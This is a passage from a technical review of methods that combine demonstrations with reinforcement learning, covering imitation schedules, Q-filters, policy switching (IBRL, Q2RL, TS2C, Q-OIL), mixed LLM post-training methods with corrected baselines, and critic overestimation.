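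The schedule suited these tasks. When the hand reached 90% success, the multiple was still between 6% and 21% of its initial value, so the demonstrations had some influence throughout. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fade, because the learners without demonstrations lacked both the cloned starting policy and the imitation term. The recordings also showed only successful attempts, so copying them for too long would have done little harm. This may be why the results were not very sensitive to the two constants.

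### When the schedule doesn't fit the task

A fixed schedule can reduce the imitation loss too early. Suppose a slower learner can't hold the hammer reliably until iteration 150. By then the multiple is 0.05% of its initial value, too small for the demonstrations to help the learner with the swing. In an actor-critic method, the demonstrations may also stop guiding the actor before the critic is reliable. An abrupt switch away from imitation is the extreme case, and the arm trained by Nair and colleagues lost its cloned skill within one epoch of such a switch.

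A schedule can also reduce the imitation loss too late. If a learner overtakes a weak demonstrator at iteration 10, the multiplier on the imitation loss is still at 60% and takes another 35 iterations to fall to 10%. Throughout that time, the loss pulls the learner back towards the actions of a demonstrator it already outperforms.

Both problems can occur even if every value estimate is accurate. The right speed for shrinking the imitation loss also depends on settings unrelated to the demonstrator. DAPG's schedule counts iterations, so halving the number of attempts per iteration would halve the practice the learner gets before the weight on the demonstrations fades.

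### A fading weight against a Q-filter

The Q-filter is a form of automatic fading, since it should reject more demonstrations as the learner improves. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* compared it directly with a fixed schedule. Its method, TD3fG, first clones 100 recordings of mixed quality into a separate network, the generator, which can then suggest an action in any state. The actor's loss is

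L = (1 − t/T) ‖π(s) − G(s)‖² − (t/T) Q(s,π(s))

where G(s) is the generator's action, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The actor only imitates at first, and the critic's influence grows from zero as the imitation fades. The method also adds the generator's action to the exploration noise during the first half of training.

The test used three simulated walking tasks, with recordings from partly trained programs.

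| Task | Average of the demonstrations | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,636 | 2,376 | 1,810 | 4,704 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,946 | 5,102 | 1,631 | 7,602 |
| Walker2d | 2,872 | 2,319 | 3,156 | 4,065 |

The fading weight performed best on all three tasks. The paper's two suggested reasons, the filter's abrupt switching and the critic's inaccurate early estimates, don't easily explain the size of its lead over the filter. On two tasks, the learner with the filter did worse than an ordinary learner without demonstrations, which is what would remain if the filter rejected everything. On those tasks, the filter may also have let through poor suggestions from the generator.

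This filter also differs from the original in that it compares the actor's action with the generator's imitation of the demonstrator, not with a recorded action. In a state unlike any in the recordings, the generator's action may be little better than a guess, and rejecting it would be correct. The result is therefore good evidence for starting with imitation and introducing the critic gradually, but weaker evidence against filtering real demonstrations.

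### Comparing the learner with one that has no teacher

A schedule can respond to the learner's performance instead of the clock. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, did this by training two policies side by side. The main policy learns from rewards and from a teacher, a program that can supply an action in any state. The auxiliary policy learns from rewards alone. The weight on imitation rises while the main policy is ahead and falls while it is behind:

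weight = α/(1 + λ)

λ ← λ − μ[J(main) − J(auxiliary)]

J is a policy's expected return, and μ is a step size. Because λ can't go below zero, the weight never exceeds α. When α and λ are both 1, the weight is 0.5. If the main policy then falls behind and λ rises to 3, the weight drops to 0.25. If the main policy instead moves ahead and λ falls to 0, the weight rises to 1.

Measuring both returns directly would take many extra attempts, so the method uses learned advantages to estimate their difference from stored experience. Errors in the critic can therefore still affect the weight. But the estimate is an average over many states, so near-ties between individual actions should affect it less than they affect the Q-filter.

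The method is designed mainly for teachers that know something the learner doesn't. In the Tiger Door maze, a goal and a trap swap places at random. The teacher can see which is which and walks straight to the goal. The learner can't, so if it copies the teacher, it picks the wrong branch half the time. It should first detour to a button that reveals the goal, but the teacher never makes that detour.

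Shenfeld and colleagues tested a harder version of the problem, in which a simulated robot hand must turn a pen to a target angle using only touch sensors and the positions of its own joints. The teacher, which also had access to the pen's position, succeeded in 78% of attempts. The combined method reached 73%, compared with 54% for imitation alone and 47% for reinforcement learning alone. The weight on imitation started high and fell during training without a preset schedule, and this adaptive weight beat every fixed weight they tried on the hand.

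In Tiger Door, the learner reached 100% success even with a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time. In Lava Crossing, where reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, teachers with success rates of 100%, 80% and 40% produced learners with success rates of 100%, 97% and 65%.

Lava Crossing also points to the method's main weakness, which is that the comparison is informative only if the auxiliary policy can learn something. If it keeps failing, the main policy looks good by comparison however poor the teacher is, and the weight stays high. The two policies share their stored experience, which helps the auxiliary policy but doesn't guarantee that it learns. The learner can also get stuck near the teacher's strategy when the better one is very different, because the policies in between may perform worse than imitation.

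The method uses one weight for every state, so it can't follow the teacher in one part of a task and ignore it in another. Setting the weight state by state doesn't easily fix this. ADVISOR, an earlier method, relies less on the teacher in states where a pure imitator can't reproduce the teacher's actions. In Tiger Door, an imitator can follow the teacher as far as the fork, so ADVISOR relies on the teacher up to that point, by which time the learner has missed the turn to the button.

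### A tolerance around the demonstrations

Another option is to let the demonstrations act only when the learner strays too far from them. Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, argue that a permanent imitation penalty changes the problem being solved. Where reward and penalty pull in different directions, training settles at a compromise, which is generally not the policy with the highest return. They replace the penalty with a constraint:

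maximise the return, subject to D(learner, demonstrator) ≤ d

D measures how much the learner and the demonstrator differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. While D is within the tolerance d, the learner follows the reward alone. If D starts so far above d that no small update can bring it within the tolerance, the method ignores the reward and reduces D until a small update can.

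The right tolerance is hard to guess. On the HalfCheetah task, a large fixed tolerance made the demonstrations useless, and a very small one limited the final performance. Jing and colleagues therefore start with a small tolerance and multiply it by 1 + ε at every iteration. With ε = 0.001, it doubles about every 690 iterations. The tolerance still follows a fixed schedule, but the schedule controls how far the learner may deviate from the demonstrations rather than the weight of the imitation loss, so a poorly chosen growth rate matters only when the learner reaches that limit.

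In the main tests, each learner had a sparse reward and a single demonstration recorded from a partly trained program. The clearest result came from the four-legged Ant robot, where the demonstration scored 1,942.

| Method | Score on Ant |
|---|---|
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | −5,377 |
| Fixed penalty | −3,711 |
| Fading penalty | −117 |
| Growing tolerance | 2,646 |

Fading the penalty avoided most of the damage caused by the fixed penalty, but the learner beat the demonstrator only with the tolerance. The gap was smaller on simple tasks. The method assumes that the best policy is fairly close to the demonstrations. If the demonstrator's strategy is completely different from the best one, the constraint keeps the learner away from the best strategy until the tolerance has grown large enough.

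### Expert solutions in language-model training

Researchers face the same choice when they train language models to solve maths problems. The demonstrator is usually a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1. The learner can copy its solutions by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. The learner can also write its own solutions and receive a reward of 1 when the final answer is correct.

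In this setting, the model can attempt the same question several times from the same starting point, which a robot can rarely do with a task, and a program can check every answer. The share of correct attempts directly measures how well the learner does on that question, so no critic is needed to estimate it. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average reward across a group of attempts as the baseline for each attempt's advantage.

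Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, add one expert solution to seven of the model's own for each question. In their experiments, a solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the average is 1/8 and the expert's solution has an advantage of 0.875. If four succeed, its advantage drops to 0.375, the same as that of each correct solution from the model. If all seven succeed, the advantage is zero and imitation stops on that question. The method, LUFFY, averaged 50.1% on six maths tests, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 40.1% for reinforcement learning with an ordinary supervised loss on expert solutions.

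*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which turns the imitation loss on or off for each question. The model attempts each question eight times. If the share of correct answers is at or below a threshold, the model learns to copy the expert's solution; otherwise it learns only from its own attempts. The threshold was zero for the Qwen models, so one correct answer was enough to stop the copying, and 2/8 for the weaker Llama model.

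Eight attempts give only a rough measurement of the model's success rate. A model that can solve a question 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. It will then imitate the expert unnecessarily, which is fairly harmless when the expert's solution is correct. Imitation can also end too early, because a single correct answer reached through bad reasoning can be enough to stop it. Success is also measured over a whole solution, so it can't identify which of the expert's steps were better than the model's.

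CHORD, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, uses a schedule instead:

L = (1 − μ) L_RL + μ L_SFT

In one comparison, lowering the imitation loss's weight, μ, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then holding it there beat fixed weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers also varied how long to clone before switching entirely to reinforcement learning, and the best length depended on the task. Longer cloning was better for maths, but a single pass over the demonstrations was better for using software tools (77.2% against 76.1%).

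Another version adjusts the imitation weight according to success, with μ = max(0, τ − average reward). On the tool-use task it scored 78.1% with τ = 0.5, slightly better than the fixed schedule's 77.6%. With τ = 0.7 it scored 75.6%, worse than the 77.1% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. At an average reward of 0.6, the imitation weight is zero with τ = 0.5 but still 0.1 with τ = 0.7. This version therefore still needs tuning, because someone has to choose the level of success at which imitation stops.

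The best version of CHORD kept μ fixed at 0.1 and weighted each token (a word or part of a word) by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives it. This weight is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The model trained this way copied less of the expert's style. Its maths solutions averaged 2,444 tokens, compared with 6,081 under the fading schedule and 6,132 for the expert. LUFFY gives more weight to unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% gets about a third of the maximum weight in LUFFY but 4% in CHORD. Neither rule measures whether the expert's token is better than the model's own choice.

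Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, set the supervised weight from the model's uncertainty:

w = 0.5 exp(−H)

The weight on imitation depends on H, the entropy of the model's predictions, which is zero when the model is certain. The weight is 0.5 at H = 0 and 0.18 at H = 1, so it rises rather than shrinks if the model becomes more certain during training. The aim is to keep the expert's solutions from disrupting a model that is still uncertain. Replacing this weight with a constant of 1 lowered the average score from 59.1% to 55.1%. But the adaptive weight never exceeds 0.5, so the drop may come from too much imitation and not from the loss of adaptation. The method also includes expert solutions in the group, as LUFFY does, so part of its imitation still responds to measured success.

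### Corrected baselines

All these methods appeared to beat the standard sequence of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that several of the comparisons used faulty baselines. Training software often splits a batch into smaller pieces, and a bug in one widely used package discarded the corrections from every piece except the first. A second bug averaged the loss incorrectly when solutions differed in length. Fixing both raised the supervised score on a mixed set of tests from 48.3% to 54.0%. The first bug caused most of the drop in score and affected only the baselines, because the mixed methods' software didn't use the faulty package. The second bug was also present in early versions of that software. SRFT's supervised baseline was weak because of its training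 settings rather than these bugs.

The next table compares the corrected baselines with the published scores of the mixed methods, all for the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | What controls imitation | Average on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Measured success on each question | 50.1% |
| HPT | Measured success on each question, as a switch | 52.7% |
| SRFT | The model's uncertainty and measured success | 53.2% |
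| Supervised training alone | Always on | 52.2% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | One switch at a set time | 57.0% |

Lv and colleagues had reported only 46.5% for the last of these. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected sequence scored 43.7% and the best mixed method 21.5%. The supervised phase let the Llama model start reinforcement learning with a success rate of about 60%, whereas the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. SRFT still led on science and general-knowledge questions, 62.5% to 59.9%.

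The simplest schedule, full imitation followed by none, therefore beat the methods that respond to measured success. But there was little reason to override the demonstrator early in these experiments, because DeepSeek-R1 was much stronger than the models that copied it, and Yan and colleagues had removed solutions with wrong answers from the shared dataset. A long imitation phase could do more harm with a weak demonstrator.

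Limozin and colleagues did not test CHORD, whose learner had already been trained to follow instructions and had its own way of solving problems. A single pass of cloning lowered that learner's tool-use score from 46.2% to 34.0%, so the standard sequence may suit it less well. However, Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran their supervised training on software with the averaging bug, which may have exaggerated CHORD's lead over that sequence. The bug can't explain CHORD's lead over reinforcement learning without demonstrations, which was ten percentage points on one maths test but only 1.4 on tool use.

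## Choosing between the imitator's action and the learner's at each step

Filters, weights and schedules all control what the learner trains to copy, so the demonstrator's skill and the learner's own discoveries share the same network, where either can overwrite the other. Another design keeps the imitator as a separate policy and chooses between its action and the learner's at every step. Each override lasts one step, and the imitator can take over again at the next. But the robot acts on a wrong choice immediately, whereas a wrong filter decision only changes a training update.

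### Two policies and one critic

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, first clone a policy from the demonstrations and then freeze it. A second policy learns from reward in the usual way. In each state, both policies propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value:

a = whichever of a_IL and a_RL has the higher Q(s,a)

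Here a_IL is the imitator's action and a_RL is the learner's. The method, IBRL, makes the same choice when it computes the critic's targets:

y = r + γ max[Q(s′,a_IL), Q(s′,a_RL)]

Suppose the arm has just moved above the block, and the critic estimates a value of −18 for the imitator's next action and −22 for the learner's. An ordinary critic would use the learner's action, so the target for the approach would be −1 + 0.98 × (−22) = −22.56. IBRL uses the imitator's action because its estimate is higher, which gives a target of −1 + 0.98 × (−18) = −18.64. A good approach therefore doesn't get a lower value because the learner would fail at the grasp that follows, since the imitator can do the grasp instead.

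This design needs no weight or schedule for imitation, and the two policies can use different networks. Hu and colleagues found that a deep image network worked better for cloning and a shallower one worked better for reinforcement learning. However, the finished system still needs both policies and the critic to act.

Always taking the higher-rated action can leave a good action untried. If the critic is a table of values and starts with too low a value for the learner's action, the robot always takes the imitator's action and the low value never changes. A soft variant of IBRL chooses between the two at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(10Q), where Q is the critic's value for each action. If the imitator's action has a value of 0.6 and the learner's 0.5, the robot still takes the learner's action 27% of the time. The soft variant worked better when the policies received exact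 positions as input. With camera images, always taking the higher-rated action was enough, possibly because every update to a large image network also shifts many other estimates.

Hu and colleagues tested IBRL on six simulated and three real tasks, with a reward only for success. They compared it with other methods, including one that fine-tuned a cloned policy with reinforcement learning, using a cloning loss that weakened as the critic rated the new policy above the original. This method and IBRL did about equally well on four easy simulated tasks. On the hardest, fitting a square nut onto a peg using camera images, only IBRL solved the task within 500,000 steps, while the other methods' success rates stayed below 60%.

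The hardest real-world task was hanging a cloth on a hook, with 30 demonstrations to learn from. IBRL succeeded in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 65% for the cloned policy and 35% for the better of the two rival learners. In another test, the robot had to lift a block that was partly outside the camera's view. The cloned policy always failed because no demonstration began that way, but IBRL succeeded in 95% of attempts.

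Part of IBRL's lead came from dropout, a separate technique that randomly switches off half of the actor's units during training. Adding dropout to the competing methods narrowed the gap but did not close it. Removing the imitator from either action selection or the critic's targets slowed learning, and removing it from the targets did more harm.

### How often the imitator acts

Hu and colleagues recorded how often the robot took the imitator's action. The share started low, rose, and then usually declined as the learner improved, though it never fell to zero. In the cloth task it rose throughout training, probably because the learner had not yet caught up. Bøhn and colleagues found a similar low start with the Q-filter. In both cases, the cause appears to be that the actor quickly finds actions that the untrained critic overrates. IBRL recovers because the robot tries these actions and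 they fail, and because its buffer contains demonstrations, which raise the critic's estimates of the imitator's actions.

A weak imitator slows IBRL down but does not necessarily limit its final performance. Hu and colleagues trained one on less skilled demonstrations, which took 271 steps on average instead of 149. This imitator succeeded less than half as often as the usual one, but IBRL eventually performed about as well with it. However, the critic was still learning from the better demonstrations, which stayed in the buffer.

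Demonstrations train the critic mainly in the states they cover. In *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and Sloth (2025) argue that exploration takes the robot outside those states, where the critic may underrate the imitator's action. So their method compares the mean value of the imitator's actions over demonstrated states with the mean value of the learner's actions over states from the replay buffer.

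The estimates for the imitator should be more reliable in demonstrated states, but the comparison no longer shows which action is better in the robot's current state. Shen and Sloth acknowledge that their method may keep choosing an imitator that can't recover from an unfamiliar state. The method outperformed IBRL at opening a drawer in simulation, but the test had only two runs per method. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the new rule may not explain the gain.

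### Recovering values from a cloned policy

In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) estimate the imitator's values before the learner starts to act. Their method, Q2RL, needs only the cloned policy and some practice runs, so it also works when someone else trained the policy and didn't share the demonstrations.

The method assumes that the policy favours more valuable actions in a particular way:

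π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α is the temperature. Taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + α log Z(s)

The policy supplies π(a|s), but Z(s) is unknown. To find it, take the average of both sides over the policy's own actions. The average of Q is the state's value, V(s). The average of log π is −H(s), where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. So α log Z(s) = V(s) + αH(s), and therefore

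Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log π(a|s) + αH(s)

To estimate V(s), the robot runs the cloned policy for 50 or 100 episodes in simulation, and a network learns to predict the returns. In one test, 25 episodes were enough for competitive results. The other two terms come directly from the policy, with α set to 1.

Suppose the cloned policy collects an average return of −20 from the state above the block. The distance it lowers the gripper is normally distributed, with a mean of 4 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The formula then gives a value of −19.5 for lowering it by 4 cm, −20 for 5 cm and −21.5 for 6 cm.

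The −20 is based on measured returns, but the differences between the actions reflect only how likely the imitator is to choose each one. If the demonstrators habitually lowered the gripper too slowly, the slow movement would get the highest value. The formula assumes that the actions the demonstrators preferred in a given state are the better ones, so any improvement on those preferences has to come from the learner.

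Dodeja and colleagues also tested policies that break the assumption. These policies chose a fixed action for each state and added random noise to it. On a lifting task, success dropped at first but recovered during reinforcement learning.

### One frozen critic and one that learns

Q2RL keeps two copies of the recovered values. The first, Q_BC, stays frozen and scores the imitator's action. The second, Q_RL, continues to learn and scores the learner's action. The robot takes the imitator's action when

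Q_BC(s,a_BC) > Q_RL(s,a_RL)

and the learner's action otherwise. The imitator never changes, so the true return from following it doesn't change either. Freezing its score protects it from errors that the other critic picks up during training. The learner's actor also has a small cloning loss that keeps it near the imitator.

The two scores may not be comparable, because Q_BC estimates the return if the imitator stays in control, while Q_RL estimates the return if the learner does. Bøhn and colleagues' filter has the same mismatch, which made every action by a skilled program look good.

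The mismatch matters less when the choice is which policy acts. If both estimates were exact, a robot that always followed the policy with the higher estimate would do at least as well as either policy alone. After each step, it could stay with the same policy and collect the estimated return, or switch if the other policy now had a higher estimate.

In practice, both estimates contain errors, with different causes. One error comes from the fixed temperature, α. Doubling every reward should double the differences between action values, but the cloned policy's probabilities stay the same, so the differences recovered from them don't change. Dodeja and colleagues multiplied the reward for success by between 4 and 10, depending on the task, and kept α at 1 throughout.

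Another error affects policies that are mixtures of Gaussians. Their entropy has no exact formula, so Q2RL uses an upper bound, which raises the score of every action the imitator proposes. If a policy mixes two identical Gaussians equally, the bound is too high by log 2, or about 0.69. With a penalty of 1 per step, that error equals the penalty for more than half a step.

The frozen score can also go out of date. In one real task, a robot had to collect two parts from bins. The practice runs for Q_BC used the original layout, where the cloned policy succeeded 95% of the time, but in the test layout the policy succeeded only 35% of the time. Q_BC therefore probably overestimated the imitator, and more experience could not correct it because the score was frozen.

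Even so, Dodeja and colleagues found that scoring the two actions separately worked much better than scoring both with the same learning critic. With separate scoring, a randomly initialised Q_RL did about as well as one that started from the recovered values. The gain therefore seems to come more from keeping a fixed score for the imitator than from how the learner's critic is initialised. They still started Q_RL from the recovered values because this keeps the robot's early behaviour closer to the imitator's.

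### Results with and without demonstrations

The next table shows final success rates on three simulated tasks in which the policies received exact positions. Dodeja and colleagues ran each method with and without demonstrations in the replay buffer.

| Task | Cloned policy | IBRL, with | Q2RL, with | IBRL, without | Q2RL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 58% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
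| Move a can | 60% | 54% | 85% | 0% | 82% |
| Fit a square nut | 58% | 94% | 81% | 0% | 76% |

Without demonstrations, IBRL did far worse than the imitator it could have followed. When the untrained critic overrates the learner's arbitrary actions, the buffer contains no successes to correct it. The learner's interruptions probably also stop the imitator from completing the task, so the robot never collects a success. Adding Q2RL's cloning loss to IBRL helped, but it still did worse than Q2RL.

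IBRL outperformed Q2RL on the nut task when demonstrations were in the buffer, perhaps because of Q2RL's cloning loss, which Dodeja and colleagues note can prevent perfect success rates. Their version of IBRL used only the current observation, whereas the original used the last three, so the IBRL scores they report may be too low.

In the experiments on a real robot arm, policies were cloned from 50 to 100 demonstrations, and each learner then trained for up to two and a half hours. IBRL's buffer contained demonstrations or other recorded episodes on all three tasks.

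| Task | Cloned policy | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Assemble a pipe | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Collect parts, changed layout | 35% | 0% | 70% |

On pipe assembly, Q2RL succeeded 3.75 times as often as the cloned policy, partly because the cloned policy was weak. The robot typically used the imitator's actions to grasp and align the pipe, then the learner's to insert it with a clearance of 1–2 mm. Each figure comes from 20 attempts with the best saved version of a policy, which tends to overstate the learners' success rates. But the gap between IBRL's 0% and Q2RL's 75% is too large for this to explain. In a separate peg test without demonstrations in the buffer, IBRL again scored 0% and Q2RL scored 100%.

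During IBRL's training on the peg task, the arm twice pressed against the board with excessive force and shut down with a fault. Q2RL had no such incidents, which Dodeja and colleagues credit to the combination of the cloning loss, the separate scores and the initial values. Two incidents are too few to measure a difference in risk, but they show that choosing between policies can cause physical harm before the critic has had time to learn from it.

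### A teacher that takes over

The demonstrator can also stay present during training and take control when needed. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, using a teacher program that can act in any state. In earlier systems, the teacher took over whenever the student acted differently, so a student could never learn to overtake if its cautious teacher always followed a slow car.

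Their method, TS2C, lets the student act differently unless its action looks clearly worse. The teacher takes over when

V_T(s) − Q_T(s,a_S) > ε

V_T is the expected return if the teacher drives from now on. Q_T is the expected return if the student's action a_S comes first and the teacher drives from the next step. Both values are calculated with the teacher driving afterwards, so they are comparable, unlike the two scores in Q2RL. But they don't include what the student could do next. Pulling out to overtake may look pointless if the teacher would drop back behind the slow car right after. The tolerance ε leaves some room for such moves.

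The tolerance also gives a guarantee. Each step by the student costs at most ε, so if the values are exact, the return from shared driving can fall short of the teacher's by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

With the paper's settings of ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, this is 120, six times the bonus for reaching the destination. The guarantee is therefore weak in practice, and it doesn't cover errors in the value estimates.

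TS2C first records 50,000 steps of the teacher driving with random noise added, then trains ten networks on this data to estimate the teacher's values. The teacher also takes over when these networks disagree strongly. The student receives a penalty of 1 for the step before each takeover, which encourages it to avoid situations where it needs help. Xue and colleagues chose the thresholds so that the teacher drove less than 5% of the time on average.

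Xue and colleagues trained students in a driving simulator with 100 road scenes and tested them on 50 others. The teachers were programs saved at three stages of their own training. The TS2C student reached a similar level with all three teachers within 200,000 steps and outperformed the weaker ones. Students under two older takeover rules stayed close to the level of a weak or medium teacher and crashed or left the road more often during training. TS2C performed poorly when the researchers gave it the old rule, based on differences in actions, which is good evidence that the value comparison matters.

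The old rule did best on one simple task, balancing a pendulum, where the action is a single number and the teacher's choice is already close to the best. However, all the teachers were programs, and a person could hardly drive 50,000 noisy steps in advance and then propose an action at every step.

### Corrections from people

A person supervising a robot decides when to take over, and the critic cannot override that decision in the moment. The learner can override the correction only later, by learning to act differently in the same state. How much weight the learner should give the correction depends on when and how people intervene, which Teegavarapu and colleagues examined in their recordings of people supervising a simulated robot.

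People intervened when the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. They didn't seem to be reacting to a bad current action, as the teacher does in TS2C, because a separately trained reference critic rated the robot's actions about the same when people intervened as when they didn't.

In new data, a model based on nine steps of progress predicted 61% of the steps with interventions, and 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. A model based on the current action predicted 45% of those steps, with 11% of its predicted interventions happening. Progress predicted interventions better than the current action did, although most of the interventions either model predicted didn't happen.

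The reference critic also measures how much worse the corrections were than ordinary demonstrations. The robot would take 3.16 times as long as necessary to reach the goal after a typical correction, compared with 1.91 times after a demonstrated action. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant, so a Q-filter using this critic would have rejected 30% to 48% of the corrections.

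The learning method Q-OIL treats corrections as suggestions worth exploring. It adds a bonus b to the reward for every step under human control, usually 0.025, compared with 1 for success. This works much like the tolerance that Rigter and colleagues added to the Q-filter, because another action must beat the correction by more than the bonus before the critic rates it higher. Q-OIL also trains the actor with a lightly weighted cloning loss on the corrections. As the robot improves and people intervene less, the corrections become a smaller share of the buffer and influence training less.

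With a single critic, the bonus would spread. Suppose the robot gets stuck and a person then controls it for 20 steps. If the policy learns to repeat those steps, bootstrapping could add about 0.45 to the value of the action that got the robot stuck, nearly half the reward for success. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics:

y_task = r + γQ_task(s′, π(s′))

y_opt = r + b + γQ_task(s′, π(s′))

The actor follows the optimistic critic, Q_opt, but both critics' targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The person's own actions each get a bonus of 0.025, which doesn't carry back to the mistake that preceded them. In simulated tests, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew.

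Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL had the highest success rates. On three tasks with a real robot arm, where one person supervised, Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods tested, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

They also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained robot policy on two-armed tasks. The main method they compared it with combined reinforcement learning with cloning of the corrections, which is equivalent to Q-OIL with a bonus of zero.

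| Task | Success, rival | Success, Q-OIL | Human control, rival | Human control, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The success rates come from 30 attempts at the bottle task and only 10 at the pouring task. In further simulations, Teegavarapu and colleagues used a program as the supervisor and varied its skill. When the supervisor never failed, methods that simply imitated its corrections were competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisor.

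## How a critic comes to overrate the learner's own actions

Q-filters, advantage weights and choices between two policies all depend on comparing estimated values. As Bøhn and colleagues noted for the Q-filter, this comparison favours the learner because only the learner's action was chosen for its high estimate. This bias remains even if the critic overestimates and underestimates equally often.

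### The advantage of being selected

Suppose the demonstrated action is truly better than every alternative by 1, and each of the critic's estimates has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone picks an alternative without looking at the estimates, the critic ranks it above the demonstrated action when its error is larger by more than 1. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability is

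1 − Φ(1/√2) = 0.24

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

A learner uses its estimates to choose which alternative to propose. If it proposes the highest-rated of ten, it keeps the demonstrated action only if that action's estimate is higher than all ten others. When the error in the demonstrated action's estimate is e, this happens with probability Φ(1 + e)¹⁰. The average over e is 0.32, so the learner wrongly overrides the demonstrator 68% of the time.

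| Alternatives to choose from | Average error of the highest-rated one | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 68% |

Choosing the highest estimate introduces a bias even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. With ten alternatives, the chosen one is overrated by 1.54 on average, which is more than the demonstrated action's true lead. A neural network makes similar errors on similar actions, so ten almost identical grips give the learner fewer than ten independent chances to find an overrated one. But an actor's action can move a long way over thousands of updates, which gives the actor many such chances.

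Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a prime cause of failures in Q-learning. If n actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

For five actions and errors of up to 0.3, this is 0.2. The effect is greatest when all the actions are equally good, and disappears when the best action's lead is too large for the errors to change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected it to be strong in finely divided movement tasks, where many small movements lead to equally good places, and weaker in games with few good moves. The robot arm task, with fifty actions a second, is of the first kind. Selection also inflates values most when actions are nearly tied, which is the condition Bøhn and colleagues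 blamed for the Q-filter's erratic decisions.

Small errors can cause failure. Thrun and Schwartz analysed one worst case in which a learner with five actions needs 60 steps to reach a reward of 1. They expect Q-learning to fail in this case if ε exceeds 0.0094. Discounting leaves only small differences between the values of neighbouring states, so a slight overestimate can reverse their order. In their experiments, a simulated robot had to drive around an obstacle to a goal worth 1. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more.

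### Taking the lower of two estimates

The robot arm's actor follows the slope of the critic's estimates instead of picking the action with the highest estimate from a list. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that this also causes overestimation. They compare the updated actor with an imaginary one whose update follows the slope of the true values. If the steps are small enough, the critic rates the actual actor higher, but the imaginary actor's true value is at least as high. So the critic must overrate the actual actor unless it underrates the imaginary one on average.

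To check this in practice, they used two tasks, in which simulated robots hop and walk, to test the algorithm that Nair and colleagues used for the arm. During training, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the average with the discounted returns from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the returns on both tasks.

The same problem arises without an actor. In *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies*, Schoch and Ryll (2026) combine a critic with a planner that searches for good sequences of movements, and they warn that the planner "will immediately exploit critic mismatches".

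Fujimoto and colleagues found that double Q-learning, in the form DQfD uses, helped little in actor-critic learning, where the actor changes so slowly that the current network and its older copy give nearly the same estimates. Their method, TD3, instead trains two critics from different starting weights and uses the lower estimate in the target for both:

y = r + γ min[Q₁(s′,π(s′)), Q₂(s′,π(s′))]

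In the earlier example, the first critic overrates the action it scores highest among ten alternatives by an average of 1.54. A second critic with independent errors is no more likely to overrate that action than any other, so the lower of the two estimates is close to the true value on average. Real critics learn from the same records and targets, so their errors are not independent and some overestimation can remain.

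TD3 also adds noise to the action in the target and updates the actor half as often as the critics. The next table shows how much the minimum contributes, with average scores from the end of training over ten runs.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

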